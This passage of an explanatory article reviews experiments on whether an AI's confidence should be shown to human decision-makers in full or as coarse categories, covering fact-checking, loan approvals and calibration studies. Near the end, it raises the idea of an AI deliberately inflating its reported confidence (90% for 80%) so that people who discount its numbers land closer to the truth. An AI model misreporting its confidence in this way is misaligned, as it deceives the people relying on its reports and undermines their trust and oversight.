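The estimated curve dipped in the middle, which favours disclosure. When x was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, so their own research clearly helped. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI.

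In a second stage, about 2,000 other people judged eight statements under each of five policies. One policy was a three-level report, which Agarwal and colleagues call a *stoplight*. It grouped values into three ranges and showed participants the average for the range, which was 0.24 for values below 0.40, 0.57 for those from 0.40 to 0.68, and 0.81 for those above 0.68. Two other policies automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the rest to people.

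| Policy | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without x | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, with the full x | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without x | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the full x | 75.1% | 74.9% |

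The comparison between three levels and the full value is again direct evidence. The difference was 0.2 points in favour of three levels, which could easily be due to chance (p = .72). The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of 1.4 points reliably, so its null result is much firmer than those from small alarm studies. Withholding the exact value had no measurable benefit or harm. The earlier calculations also suggested that a few well-placed categories would preserve most of an aid's information.

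The method's predictions were off by at most 1.6 points. The largest error was for people who didn't see x. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for them.

Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over showing people the full value for every statement. Showing people its assessment of the remaining statements hardly helped. Full automation would have been less accurate, at 73.3%, so people still improved the results on the uncertain statements.

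### Too much faith in oneself or too little in the AI?

The dot experiments couldn't show whether people underrate an aid or overrate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two errors by comparing people's judgments with and without the AI's assessment.

Among the fact-checkers, overconfidence was the main problem. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ideal weighting would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points, correcting overconfidence alone by 1.7, and correcting neglect of the AI alone by 0.1. In a 2023 study of professional radiologists, by contrast, Agarwal and other co-authors found neglect of the AI but no overconfidence. Professionals may know their own abilities better and distrust outside advice more, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

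People put in slightly less effort when they saw x, spending about 45 seconds on a statement instead of 48, and they cut back most when the AI's confidence was high. Their own evidence became less accurate mainly for statements that the AI rated as probably false. The effect was too weak to make hiding x worthwhile.

The loan and fact-checking experiments differ in ways that could explain why a coarse report helped in only one of them. Only the fact-checkers could find information that the AI lacked. The loan messages contained an explicit "yes" or "no", while the fact-checkers' three-level report still gave a probability. Nobody in the fact-checking study saw a two-category report, so that study doesn't contradict the loan result. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a binary report would have been best if their aim had been to get people to follow the AI.

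Better AI brings the fact-checkers' situation closer to that of the loan specialists. The newer model GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. If people responded to its assessments as they did to GPT-4o's, showing them the full value would lower accuracy to 83.0%. Leaving them the 14% of statements on which the AI was least certain would give 86.7%, barely more than the AI alone.

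### When a correct probability is hard to use

Even unbiased people can also struggle with a probability. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a perfectly calibrated confidence value can make the best decisions impossible for any sensible user, meaning one who never becomes less willing to act when the AI's confidence, or their own, goes up.

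The table below gives a made-up example in which a doctor and an AI judge whether patients would benefit from a treatment. Each of the four cells represents a quarter of the patients and shows the share of them who would benefit.

| | Doctor is unsure | Doctor is fairly sure |
|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence is 60% | 55% | 65% |
| AI's confidence is 70% | 45% | 95% |

The AI is calibrated, since 60% of the patients in the upper row and 70% in the lower row would benefit. The doctor's confidence is informative too. But when the doctor is unsure, the best policy is to treat the patients the AI rates at 60% and not those it rates at 70%. No sensible doctor would do that, so the doctor will treat both groups or neither and be right half the time, when 55% was possible. Merging 60% and 70% into one category wouldn't make this doctor right less often, but it wouldn't raise the rate to 55%.

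Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence *aligned* with the person's if such reversals never happen. One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would show an unsure doctor 55% or 45%, and a fairly sure one 65% or 95%. The AI would first need the doctor's confidence as an input, and its designers would need enough past cases at each level of that confidence.

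Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for reversals in existing data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities. Participants raised their confidence when the AI's was higher, whether or not that was warranted. With the AI's help, participants outperformed the AI alone only on the cities, where there was almost no misalignment. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so these results can't establish that alignment was the reason, and the researchers advise caution.

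Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated for three of the groups, but the experimenters biased which cards people saw, so that the AI's confidence aligned well with participants' confidence in some groups and badly in another.

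In games where people's first guesses tended to be poor, the better-aligned groups scored at least 0.15 higher on the study's measure of utility. But the biased cards also changed the quality of people's own evidence, which could account for part of that gap. A cleaner comparison is between the worst-aligned group and a fourth group, which saw the same kind of misleading cards but with multicalibrated confidence values. The fourth group scored only 0.02 higher, and the evidence for that advantage was strong in one kind of game and weak in the other.

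Neither study compared a coarse report with a continuous one, so they offer only indirect evidence on the main question. They suggest that some of the trouble people have with an AI's probability comes from the probability itself, and that designers could correct the probability instead of hiding it.

### Other users and other stakes

The threshold of 50 in the loan experiment was right on average, but may not have been right for each specialist. Compared with the full score, it raised men's accuracy by 4.8 points and women's by only 1.4. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each person's decisions to predict which threshold would suit them best. They estimate that 30% of the specialists would do better with a threshold of 70 and 15% with one of 30, and that personal thresholds would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points. These estimates are based on only about ten decisions per person in each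 condition. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) preregistered a second experiment to test personal thresholds.

In their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues found that people's responses differed with their effort, understanding of the instructions and early accuracy, but tailoring the policy to these differences would hardly improve the predicted results.

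The right threshold also depends on how costly each kind of error is. The loan experiment treated a bad loan and a wrongly refused one as equally costly. If a bad loan cost four times as much as a wrongly refused one, the right threshold for the AI alone would be 80%. As with the strict binary alarm, a specialist who saw only "above 50" couldn't adjust to the new threshold until the designer changed the rule.

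### What happens as people learn

If people learn to weigh the AI's evidence properly, coarsening it no longer helps and still discards useful information. The worked example shows this for applications at odds of 1 to 10. With an α of ½, the specialist refuses all of these applicants, whether they see the scores or the category. With an α of 1 and the scores, they would approve the applicants with the top score, 71% of whom would repay. With only the category, they would give applicants rated "above" a 44% chance of repaying and refuse everyone, which lowers accuracy on these applications by about three percentage points.

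Showing a category instead of a score may also slow this learning. An operator who sees only "yes" can't find out that this answer is wrong more often when the score is just above the threshold than when it is high.

People show little sign of such learning over short periods. The fact-checkers were told the truth after every statement and still gave the AI too little influence. After ten practice decisions, the loan specialists made only 50 more, with or without the AI. An operator who uses the same aid for years might improve much more.

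Exaggeration is another way to counter under-reaction. An AI could report 90% when its estimate is 80%, so that people who discount its confidence end up nearer the truth. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this benefit may fade once people notice that the numbers are inflated. The benefit of coarsening should at least last longer, because a truthful category contains no inflation for people to notice.

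### Who pays for the hidden detail?

A bare verdict can hurt applicants when a specialist knows something the AI doesn't, such as that the applicant has just found a better job. That news might justify a loan if the AI put the chance of repayment at 49%, but not at 5%, and the specialist sees the same "no" either way. The loan experiment couldn't measure this harm because its specialists had no such information. Dreyfuss and Hoong are running further experiments in which people do have it, for example from an interview.

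The person who makes the decision may also have to answer for it. In the United States, lenders remain liable for mortgages that break the rules of the agencies that buy them, even if an automated system recommended approval. A specialist in that position has good reason to ask whether the system's recommendation was a close call.

Many specialists didn't want that detail, though. When they could choose at the end of the experiment, 69 of the 149 asked for the full score, 45 for a binary message and 35 for no AI at all. Those who wanted a binary message could set their own threshold, and specialists tended to prefer one above 50, although 50 had worked best.
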